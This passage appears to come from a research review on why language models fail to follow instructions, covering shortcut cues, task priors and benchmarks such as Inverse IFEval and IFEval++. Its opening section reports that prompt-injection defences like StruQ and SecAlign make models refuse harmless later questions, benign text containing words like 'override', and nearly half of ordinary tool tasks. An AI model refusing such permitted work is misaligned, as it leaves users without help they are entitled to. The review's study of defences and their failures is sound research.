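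Attacks in the training data often come late in the prompt, so Li and colleagues put two harmless questions in one prompt and recorded how often the models refused each. The table shows the results for MMLU, a collection of exam questions from 57 subjects.

| Model | First question refused | Second question refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no defence | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3, StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
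| Llama 3, SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, no defence | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral, StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The questions were equally harmless in both positions, so position matters. With five questions in a prompt, Mistral with StruQ became less likely to respond to each successive question.

It's less clear that the models are making a mistake, given how they were trained. Defences against prompt injection have to distinguish the user's instructions from other people's, and even a harmless instruction can come from someone else. StruQ, for instance, trains a model to prioritise a marked instruction field. A model that has learned to do the first task and ignore later ones is following a reasonable rule for documents with hidden instructions, but the rule becomes a shortcut when the later tasks also come from the user.

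The evidence on individual words is weaker. Li and colleagues report that one word common in attacks, such as "override", can raise false refusals by up to 50%, but that figure comes from LakeraGuard, a separate filter that checks prompts before a model sees them. Among the models with defence training, the largest rise was about 16 points, from 0% to 15.9% for Llama 3 with SecAlign. Mistral with SecAlign refused none of the prompts with trigger words. The comparison uses different prompts with and without the trigger words. Li and colleagues ran a better test on five filters, in which they removed the words from the same prompts.

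| Filter | Ordinary harmless prompts rejected | Prompts with trigger words rejected | Same prompts without those words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The words account for 30 points for ProtectAIv2 but only 11 of the 49 for LakeraGuard, so most of LakeraGuard's increase must come from something else in those prompts.

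In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested the same defences on harmless technical documentation containing phrases such as "override timeout settings". The undefended Llama 3 and Mistral models refused none of it. With StruQ or SecAlign, they refused between 24.6% and 70.5%. Llama 3.1 refused 0.2% with Meta SecAlign, a later defence, and 0.6% without it. A rate of 0.2% is impossible with the 61 harmless texts in the main test, so the Meta SecAlign figures probably come from a larger set and aren't directly comparable.

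Li and Zhao also gave the models 97 practical tasks that involved using tools such as email and banking software. SecAlign made both models refuse nearly half of the tasks at the first step. StruQ made about 70% of first steps unusable, mostly because the output was in the wrong format. The models had not yet read any outside text, so suspicious words in a tool's output can't have caused either problem. The training had apparently damaged the models' ability to use tools or taught them to avoid tools. With Meta SecAlign, 94.8% of first steps were valid, so training a model to resist injected instructions does not always have this effect.

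### Which planted cues take hold

How easily a model learns a cue might depend on the training method as well as the dataset. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared three methods on Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce good responses. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses pairs of better and worse responses, and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) uses responses marked as good or bad. The researchers planted a misleading pattern in either 10% or 90% of the training data. Each cell shows average accuracy for the 10% condition, followed by the 90% condition.

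| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: correct solutions contain a certain word | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Maths: correct answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Questions on a passage: correct answers contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Questions on a passage: the answer comes late | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
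| Questions on a passage: the response is "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |
| Writing with a vocabulary of three words | 38.5% → 32.9% | 40.1% → 37.1% | 38.4% → 39.9% |

In most rows, planting the pattern in 90% of the data did little harm. The main exception is SFT when nearly all the training responses were "no answer", which is unsurprising because SFT teaches a model to imitate those responses. Average scores on two further instruction-following tasks were between 0% and 13.3% at both levels, too low to tell whether the cue mattered.

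DPO and KTO seem more stable than SFT, but SFT may have changed the models more only because it used three passes through the data instead of one and a learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, four to seven times as high. Accuracy also misses some effects of a planted cue, because a model that adds an unnecessary date to a correct answer is still scored as correct.

The kind of cue made a large difference in Singh's *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (2026). Singh fine-tuned two models with about a billion parameters to classify film reviews. In one version of the data, negative reviews were in capitals and positive ones in lower case; in another, positive reviews began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". A third experiment used MNLI and varied how often word overlap predicted the label.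 The table covers training on data in which the cue held 99% of the time. It shows the gap in accuracy between test examples where the cue predicts the correct label and those where it is absent or uninformative.

| Planted cue | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | 51 points | 39 points |
| Speaker label | 30 points | 15 points |
| Word overlap | 15 points | 11 points |

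Singh proposes that a cue does harm when the model represents it in much the same way as the task itself. To measure this, Singh trained two probes on the model's internal representation, one to read the correct label and one to read the cue, then compared their weights, w_c and w_s:

|cos(w_c, w_s)|

The alignment score is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when they point in the same or opposite directions. In a later set of runs, it was 0.28 for capitals in Llama and below 0.01 for speaker labels. That fits the order of the first two rows, but not the third. In Llama, the speaker label produced twice as large a gap as word overlap, even though word overlap was clearly more aligned with the task. Penalising this alignment during training raised accuracy by exactly 10.0 points in all four cases where Singh reports a benefit, which is so regular that the result needs repeating.

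The cue's obviousness may explain more. Capitals change every word of a review, while a speaker label adds only a short prefix, and networks can rely more on the more available feature, as noted in the opening section. Word overlap is harder to compute than either cue because the model has to compare two sentences.

The number of exceptions probably also matters. With capitals in 90% of the training reviews, Llama's gap was 14 points, compared with 51 at 99%. The first runs used 2,000 reviews, so at 99% only 20 lacked the cue. When Singh trained Llama on 10,000 reviews with the same percentage, leaving 100 exceptions, its accuracy on normally written reviews was 69.6% instead of 49.0%. The larger dataset also meant more training, so the added exceptions may not account for all of the improvement. But exceptions could help explain why Shuieh and colleagues saw so little harm at 90%, where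 one example in ten lacked the planted pattern.

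## 2025–2026: instructions that go against habit, and other causes of failure

Tests from 2025 and 2026 look for task priors by giving models clear instructions that contradict what they usually do. Models may also fail to follow instructions for other reasons, such as poor counting or competing instructions, and some of these tests offer evidence for those too.

### Reversed tasks

In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (July 2026), Farajidizaji and Raina gave five Qwen3.5 models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, unusual instructions for three familiar tasks. The models had to pick a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, give the opposite of a text's sentiment, or return twice the answer to a maths problem. Each instruction came in three wordings.

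To rule out a lack of skill, Farajidizaji and Raina count only the examples that a model gets right under a normal instruction:

failure rate = P(usual answer when told otherwise | correct when asked normally)

Suppose a model normally answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. If it still gives the correct answer to 60 of those 80 when told to pick a wrong one, its failure rate is 60/80, or 75%.

The table shows failure rates for five of the nine datasets, averaged over the three wordings.

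| Parameters | RACE-Middle (questions on a passage) | ARC-Challenge (science questions) | Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | MAWPS (maths) | MultiArith (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 95.7% | 79.8% | 93.6% | 60.8% | 60.7% |
| 2 billion | 98.0% | 92.1% | 84.1% | 24.2% | 21.5% |
| 4 billion | 80.7% | 36.1% | 36.8% | 25.2% | 19.9% |
| 9 billion | 25.1% | 20.1% | 49.9% | 4.2% | 5.2% |
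| 27 billion | 4.2% | 0.5% | 8.6% | 5.6% | 17.7% |

The smallest models gave the usual answer in most cases, despite the unusual instruction. Random guessing among four options would give that answer only about 25% of the time, so the models were not simply confused by the instruction but could do the usual task and kept doing it.

On RACE-Middle, the 2-billion-parameter model's failure rate hardly varied between wordings of the reversed instruction. One wording differed from the normal instruction by only two letters ("incorrectly" instead of "correctly"), while another explicitly said not to select the correct option. The model's failures on this dataset therefore can't be mainly due to overlooking a small change in wording.

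Wording mattered a great deal for models in the middle of the size range. On a set of financial news sentences, the 9-billion-parameter model failed 57% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings, so its best and worst wordings must have differed by more than 80 points. Its 49.9% failure rate on film reviews therefore probably comes from following the instruction in some wordings but not others, rather than from failing at random on each review.

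MultiArith is the exception to the improvement with size. The largest model solved 97% of the dataset's 180 problems when asked normally, but its failure rate was 17.7%, compared with 5.2% for the next largest. That is a difference of about 31 problems to 7, too large to be explained by a few odd items, although the rate also varied by about nine points between wordings. The other two maths datasets show no comparable rise. The models had to give only the final answer, with thinking mode off, so they could not write out the original answer before doubling it. This may have made them more likely to skip the doubling, but Farajidizaji and Raina did not test that explanation, and their failure rate measures only how often a model reverts to the usual answer, which does not identify the cause.

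### Breaking the conventions of training data

IFEval, a widely used test from 2023, has 541 prompts with constraints that a program can check, such as "no commas" or a minimum number of words. Few of these constraints conflict with how models normally write. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) instead uses instructions written to break conventions found in supervised fine-tuning data. For example, people who prepare such data tend to write correct, well-formatted answers, so the data rarely include requests for spelling mistakes.

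Their test has 1,012 questions of eight kinds, half in English and half in Chinese. Language models grade the answers, and the graders agreed with human experts 98% of the time on a validation set. The table gives English scores for o3, the best of 22 models, and for two versions of a large Qwen3 model. The "thinking" version writes out its reasoning before answering.

| Kind of question | o3 | Qwen3-235B, thinking | Qwen3-235B, non-thinking |
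|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice with no correct option | 56.7 | 5.9 | 34.8 |
| Deliberate flaws, such as a set number of typos | 88.4 | 56.6 | 35.7 |
| Code without comments | 82.9 | 79.7 | 85.4 |
| Unusual formatting, such as ten pieces of advice in one paragraph | 68.4 | 57.9 | 21.7 |
| Deliberately wrong answers | 78.9 | 58.4 | 21.9 |
| Instructional induction | 70.6 | 40.3 | 46.8 |
| Instructions that change partway through | 84.6 | 64.8 | 59.3 |
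| Counterfactual answering | 82.1 | 68.5 | 51.9 |
| All questions | 75.7 | 54.2 | 40.3 |

Overall scores ranged from 30% to 76% in English and from 31% to 77% in Chinese. A smaller pair of Qwen3 models showed a similar gap: the thinking version scored 49.2% and the other 30.4%. Zhang, Lei and colleagues suggest that thinking lets a model reflect on what it learned in fine-tuning instead of simply relying on it.

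The separate rows only partly support this. The thinking version's lead comes mostly from the rows for deliberate flaws, unusual formatting, wrong answers and counterfactuals. On questions with no correct option, it did far worse than the non-thinking version. One such question says two workshops assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day and asks for the total after 20 days. The answer is 1,520, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519. A model that picks one of these options fails to point out the mistake, but it doesn't disobey an instruction, because the prompt contains no unusual request.

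Other questions test counting as well as the ability to go against habit. One requires three sentences with exactly one, two and three typos, and another requires exactly five right answers to ten easy questions. A model with no habit of spelling correctly could still miscount. The test has no conventional requests that involve the same amount of counting, so a low score can't be attributed to habit alone. Some conventions are also easy to drop. The non-thinking Qwen3 scored 85.4% on requests for code without comments, although Zhang, Lei and colleagues name comments as a standard feature of training code.

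Still, habit probably explains part of the results, because models rank differently on *Inverse IFEval* than on IFEval. For example, the non-thinking Qwen3-235B came 5th on IFEval but 15th on *Inverse IFEval*.

Newer models have improved only slightly. The results for ByteDance's *Seed2.0* models, from early 2026, include scores of 80.9 for Gemini 3 Flash, 79.6 for Gemini 3 Pro, 78.9 for Seed2.0 Pro, 72.4 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 72.3 for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 was no better than GPT-5, which had scored 73.7 in English and 76.0 in Chinese the year before. All of these models had successors by December 2026.

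A weakness of *Inverse IFEval* is that it assumes every model has the same habits. *Harness-IF* (August 2026), a test of coding agents, checks what each model does without a rule, then whether it obeys rules that oppose this default. It covers 256 rules in 60 coding tasks, and all 12 frontier models did worse on the rules that opposed their defaults. *ReFormBench* (2026) applies the idea to formatting by treating a model's unconstrained answer to a question as its habit, then asking for a different format. *Absurd World* (2026) reports a similar pattern in small reasoning tasks, where models fail specifically when the stated rules contradict what they have learned.

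### Is a task prior a shortcut?

This kind of failure can reasonably be called a shortcut. Nearly every prompt that contains a multiple-choice question calls for the correct answer, so the familiar form of the input can act as a cue for that response, even when the instruction asks for something else. The failure rate also measures the third condition in the opening section quite directly, because it shows how often the model gives its old answer when the instruction changes but the question stays the same. On the first condition, nobody has counted the examples in Qwen3.5's training data, but they very probably link such questions with correct answers.

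This failure is hard to explain as a shortcut, because a shortcut relies on a surface cue and here no particular word need supply one. By contrast, a researcher can edit the single words that set off refusals, the sentence templates that suggested a kind of answer, or the short distance in the car-wash question. A model that used the overlap rule could label a HANS pair without working out who paid whom. But a model that picks the right answer when told to pick a wrong one has presumably understood the passage and solved the question, and its mistake is in how it uses the solution.

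The definition is also too broad if any recognisable type of task counts as a cue. Every failure to follow an unusual instruction would then count as a shortcut, so the label would not help explain why a model failed.

The second condition could settle whether surface form is responsible. Researchers would keep the reversed instruction and the question but change the layout, perhaps by removing the letters A to D and putting the options in an ordinary sentence. If the model then followed the instruction more often, the layout would be part of what triggers the habit. If it still gave the usual answer, the task itself would be the trigger. Farajidizaji and Raina changed only the instruction, so their results can't distinguish these possibilities. Layout can matter, since Murray and colleagues shortened Tülu 3's answers by putting reasoning questions into a data-extraction format.

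So far, the reversed tasks are strong evidence that small models have a task prior, but much weaker evidence of a shortcut in the narrower sense. The 9-billion-parameter model's dependence on wording also suggests that the instruction and the habit are competing influences, either of which can determine the output, rather than that the model follows a fixed rule that ignores the instruction.

### Ten versions of one prompt

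If models follow an instruction only when its wording is familiar, small changes to the prompt should cause failures. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, built IFEval++ to measure this. Each of IFEval's 541 prompts has nine new versions. For a blog post about sleep with at least 400 words, these were of three types, with three versions of each:

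- **Rephrasing:** the same request in other words.
- **An added constraint:** the same request, plus an instruction to write plain text with a blank line between paragraphs. The score ignores the added part.
- **A changed constraint or task:** a post of around 450 words.

A model passes a group of ten prompts only if every answer meets its prompt's constraint, whether original or changed. GPT-5 followed 95.9% of the original prompts but passed only 78.4% of the groups, a relative drop of 18.3%.

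That sounds like sensitivity to wording, but any model that sometimes fails will do worse when it has to succeed ten times. If GPT-5's errors were independent and each version were as easy as the original, it would pass

0.959¹⁰ ≈ 0.66

or about 66% of the groups. If the version made no difference at all, GPT-5 would pass or fail all ten together, and the figure would stay at 95.9%. The actual result lies between the two.

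| Model | Original prompts | All ten, if errors were independent | All ten, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 66% | 78.4% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 92.1% | 44% | 71.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 84.3% | 18% | 61.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 61.6% | 0.8% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 0.4% | 22.2% |

Every model in the table did better than it would have if its errors were independent, so failures tend to occur in the same groups. Some requests are apparently hard however they are worded. The 61.8% relative drop for Qwen3-0.6B, the largest that Dong and colleagues report, is therefore poor evidence that this model depends on wording more than the others do.

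The version of the prompt still matters in some groups. If the new prompts were as easy as the originals, GPT-5 would have failed about two of the ten, on average, in the groups it did not pass. By default, Dong and colleagues had models choose the most likely next word each time. This removes most random variation between runs, so differences within a group should come from the prompt. But a small change to a prompt can also decide whether a borderline answer passes, even when no learned cue is involved. Running each original prompt ten times with random sampling would show how much of the drop comes from these borderline cases.

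The results are more informative when broken down by the three types of change than as an overall drop. For each type, the table shows how often a model passed both the original and all three changed versions.

| Model | Rephrased | Constraint added | Constraint or task changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 88.9% | 80.0% | 80.6% |

If GPT-5's errors were independent, it would score about 85% in each column. Rephrasing, which changes only the wording, lowered scores the least. If the models mainly depended on familiar phrases, rephrasing should have lowered scores at least as much as the other changes did.

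Dong and colleagues used perplexity, as a measure of how familiar a prompt was, to predict which prompts two Qwen models would follow. The predictions were no better than chance (0.497 and 0.529, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), which also counts against a simple dependence on familiar prompts. However, perplexity measures the whole prompt and could miss a short cue inside it.

They also let models answer each prompt several times and kept an answer that met the constraints. With three attempts, Qwen3-4B passed more groups than LLaMA-3.3-70B did with one. A model applying a fixed wrong rule should make the same mistake every time, so many of these failures must be less systematic.

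### What the rival explanations predict

If a shortcut causes a failure, the wrong response should be the one that usually goes with the cue, and changing the cue should make the failure less likely. Other causes produce different patterns of failure.

| Proposed cause | What it predicts that a shortcut does not |
|---|---|
| Too many constraints | Adding an ordinary constraint causes failures even when it fits the model's habits |
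| Weak counting | Answers miss a target by a little, and exact targets are harder than minimums |
| Long reasoning that loses the constraint | The same model complies more often with reasoning off, and fails when its reasoning stops mentioning the constraint |
| Prohibitions that prime a word | Forbidding a word makes it more likely than never mentioning it |
| Ambiguous or conflicting instructions | Failures disappear when the instruction is clear and nothing competes with it |

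The added constraints in IFEval++ are a small test of the first prediction. Plain text with blank lines between paragraphs is a conventional request for a blog post, and Dong and colleagues designed the additions to be compatible with the original constraints. But LLaMA-3.3-70B's pass rate was nine points lower on these groups than on the rephrased ones, and GPT-5's was about four points lower. A shortcut account would not obviously predict this, unless the added words happen to cue something else.

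However, the effect may not come from the number of constraints, since changing an existing constraint lowered LLaMA's performance almost as much as adding a new one. One extra constraint is also too few to show what happens with dozens. A better experiment would add constraints one at a time, including some that match the model's habits and others that oppose them. Overload should make the model fail both kinds more often, while a shortcut should mainly affect the constraints that oppose its habits.

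### Counting words

Word limits are a common source of failures on IFEval, and they are difficult even without a misleading cue. In a preliminary experiment, Dong and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B 48 writing tasks at every length from 50 to 800 words in steps of ten. Each length appeared as a minimum, a maximum and an approximate target ("around"), for a total of 10,944 prompts. The model had the most trouble with approximate targets, as we would expect if it counts poorly. A model that tends to write at length can meet a minimum without counting, but it needs some control over length to finish near a target.

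In this experiment, raising the limit from "at most 600" to "at most 610" words could make many answers fail, even though any text that meets the first limit also meets the second. Difficulty counting words doesn't fully explain this. A habit of writing answers of a certain length can't explain it either, because the looser limit should make the habit less of a problem. The small edit seems to have led the model to write a different text, which happened to be too long.

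*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) provides better evidence. It tested five Qwen3 models on IFEval with thinking on and off, keeping each model's weights and prompts the same. With thinking on, compliance with constraints that involve counting or overall structure rose by an average of 5.3 percentage points. This gain fits the explanation that the models count badly, since a model that counts badly should benefit from space to plan and check.

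Senthil Kumar formed this group of constraints after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the gain partly reflects how the group was chosen. But the same group also improved by 10.6 to 20.1 points in four Hunyuan models, whose results played no part in that choice. A shortcut account could also explain some gain, since thinking might help a model resist a habit, but it would give no reason to expect the gain in counting in particular.

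Some kinds of counting no longer cause models much trouble. Many models, including the fairly small Qwen 3.5 9B, have a perfect score on NC-Bench's *Matches sentence count*, an online test of whether a model writes the requested number of sentences. Counting may still cause failures with longer texts, because keeping track of several hundred words is much harder than counting a few sentences.

### Does reasoning lose the constraint?

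A model that reasons at length might concentrate on the problem and forget a constraint at the start of the prompt. MathIF, by Fu and colleagues, tests for this by attaching checkable instructions to maths problems. According to *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (2026), the problems range from fairly simple to olympiad level, and the test scores the answer separately from whether the model followed the instruction. Farajidizaji and Raina report that Fu and colleagues found that better mathematical reasoning did not necessarily improve compliance. A model could solve the problem and still ignore the constraint. Forgetting would explain this result, but so would a habit of answering maths problems in the usual format.

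Switching thinking on and off is a more direct test. In Senthil Kumar's experiment, thinking lowered the share of prompts that the Qwen3 models followed completely by 0.6 to 3.5 points. Three of the Hunyuan models improved and the fourth stayed the same. Although these net changes were small, 10–20% of prompts for Qwen3 switched between success and failure. Compliance with counting and structure constraints improved, but compliance with exact-form constraints, where one stray comma is enough to fail, fell by 8.5 points.

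Much of that fall seems to come from the length of the final answer, since a longer answer is more likely to contain a stray comma. When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of answers with similar lengths, the loss shrank to 1.6 to 2.3 points. This comparison leaves out the cases where thinking changed the length most, so it may understate the effect of thinking itself. Even so, forgetting can explain at most a small part of the fall.

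Senthil Kumar also used a separate model to score how relevant each part of the written reasoning was to the constraint. If models fail because their reasoning neglects the constraint, they should comply more often when the reasoning discusses it more. For counting and structure constraints, the correlation between relevance and compliance was only about 0.02. Average relevance was highest in cases where the model succeeded without thinking but failed with it, so the model had apparently considered the constraint and then failed to follow it. For exact-form constraints, the correlation was about −0.05, but a different measure of relevance gave 0.21, so the result depends on how relevance is measured.

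In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models follow instructions about their reasoning. They paired 300 questions in maths, science and common sense with instructions such as to reason in French, use only capitals or stay under a word limit. Across six open reasoning models, the reasoning followed the instructions 15.6% of the time, compared with 57.3% when the same instructions applied to the final response.

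This failure seems better explained by habit than by models losing constraints while they reason. None of the models wrote its reasoning in capitals or in JSON, a structured data format. A model that gradually forgot the instruction would probably have complied in at least some short pieces of reasoning. Training examples probably contain very little reasoning in either form. All six models did better when told to use a particular language, and DeepSeek-R1 complied every time.

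In one example, Kwon and colleagues told DeepSeek-R1 to reason about 10 + 5 in fewer than five words. The model went over the limit by first noting that the user wanted fewer than five words, so it clearly hadn't lost the instruction.

Compliance in the reasoning also tended to be lower on question sets that a model found harder. Difficult problems may distract the model from the instruction, but they also lead to longer reasoning, which offers more chances to break a rule. Fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B on examples of reasoning that followed instructions raised its compliance from 11% to 27%. This suggests that a lack of suitable examples was part of the problem, although most of the reasoning still broke the instruction.

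### Forbidden words

Telling a model not to use a word puts that word in the prompt, which might make the model more likely to write it, an effect called priming. A shortcut or habit could have a similar result. If a prompt asks for an article about sleep without the word "bed", the model may write "bed" because articles about sleep normally contain it. Unlike a shortcut or habit, priming would also make an unrelated word such as "trombone" more likely when the prompt prohibits it.

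Researchers could separate habit from priming by comparing prompts that forbid the word, mention it neutrally or leave it out. If habit is responsible, "bed" should be common and "trombone" rare in all three conditions. If priming is responsible, both words should be more common when the prompt names them. Comparing the neutral prompt with the one that forbids the word would show whether the prohibition has any effect beyond that of mentioning the word.

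Ordinary compliance tests can't make this distinction. NC-Bench's *Forbidden words eliminated* lists many 2026 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, that removed every forbidden word when editing a text. So they can obey a prohibition, but the words were already in the text, which would make any priming hard to detect. Senthil Kumar found a slight negative correlation for exact-form constraints, with failing answers coming after reasoning that discussed the rule a little more. That would fit priming, but these constraints include more than forbidden words, and the correlation changes sign with the other measure. Priming is therefore the least well supported of the five explanations.

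### Ambiguous and conflicting instructions

An apparent failure may also come from an unclear request. Comparing models with people is a good way to detect this, as Webson, Loo and colleagues showed with irrelevant and misleading prompts. The same comparison would be useful for the *Inverse IFEval* questions that have no correct option, because some people might reasonably choose the nearest number, as they would in an exam with a misprint.

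Ambiguity probably doesn't explain the failures on the reversed multiple-choice questions. The instruction "Intentionally select an incorrect option" is clear, and the prompt contains no second instruction to do the opposite. A model might have learned a general preference for telling the truth, which would compete with a request for a false answer, but that can't explain why the smallest model often failed to double a number, because the doubled number is not a false answer to the question it was asked.

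In other prompts, the conflict is explicit. Chat models often receive both a system prompt from a developer and a message from a user, and the system prompt is supposed to take priority. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (October 2026) tested models on conflicts between two tasks. Before any special training, six models gave exactly the response that the higher-priority task required in only 9.7% to 55.0% of cases.

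Conflict does not seem to be the whole explanation, because most failures would then come from choosing the wrong task. The study divided failures into failing to identify the instructions, choosing the wrong task, and choosing the right task but carrying it out incorrectly. For eight of nine models, the last group was the largest. In these cases, the model stated the right choice and then gave a wrong answer. For the ninth, Gemma4-12B, 53.9% of failures came from identifying the instructions, 39.9% from carrying out the task and only 6.2% from choosing between the two tasks.

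These proportions partly reflect strict scoring, since the response had to match the required answer in full. They also don't rule out habit, which could interfere after a model has stated the right choice. To check for that, researchers would need to know whether the wrong answers were the model's usual responses or other mistakes. The reversed-task failure rate makes this distinction because it counts only the usual answer. For example, it would not count the error if a model tried to double 12 and wrote 23.
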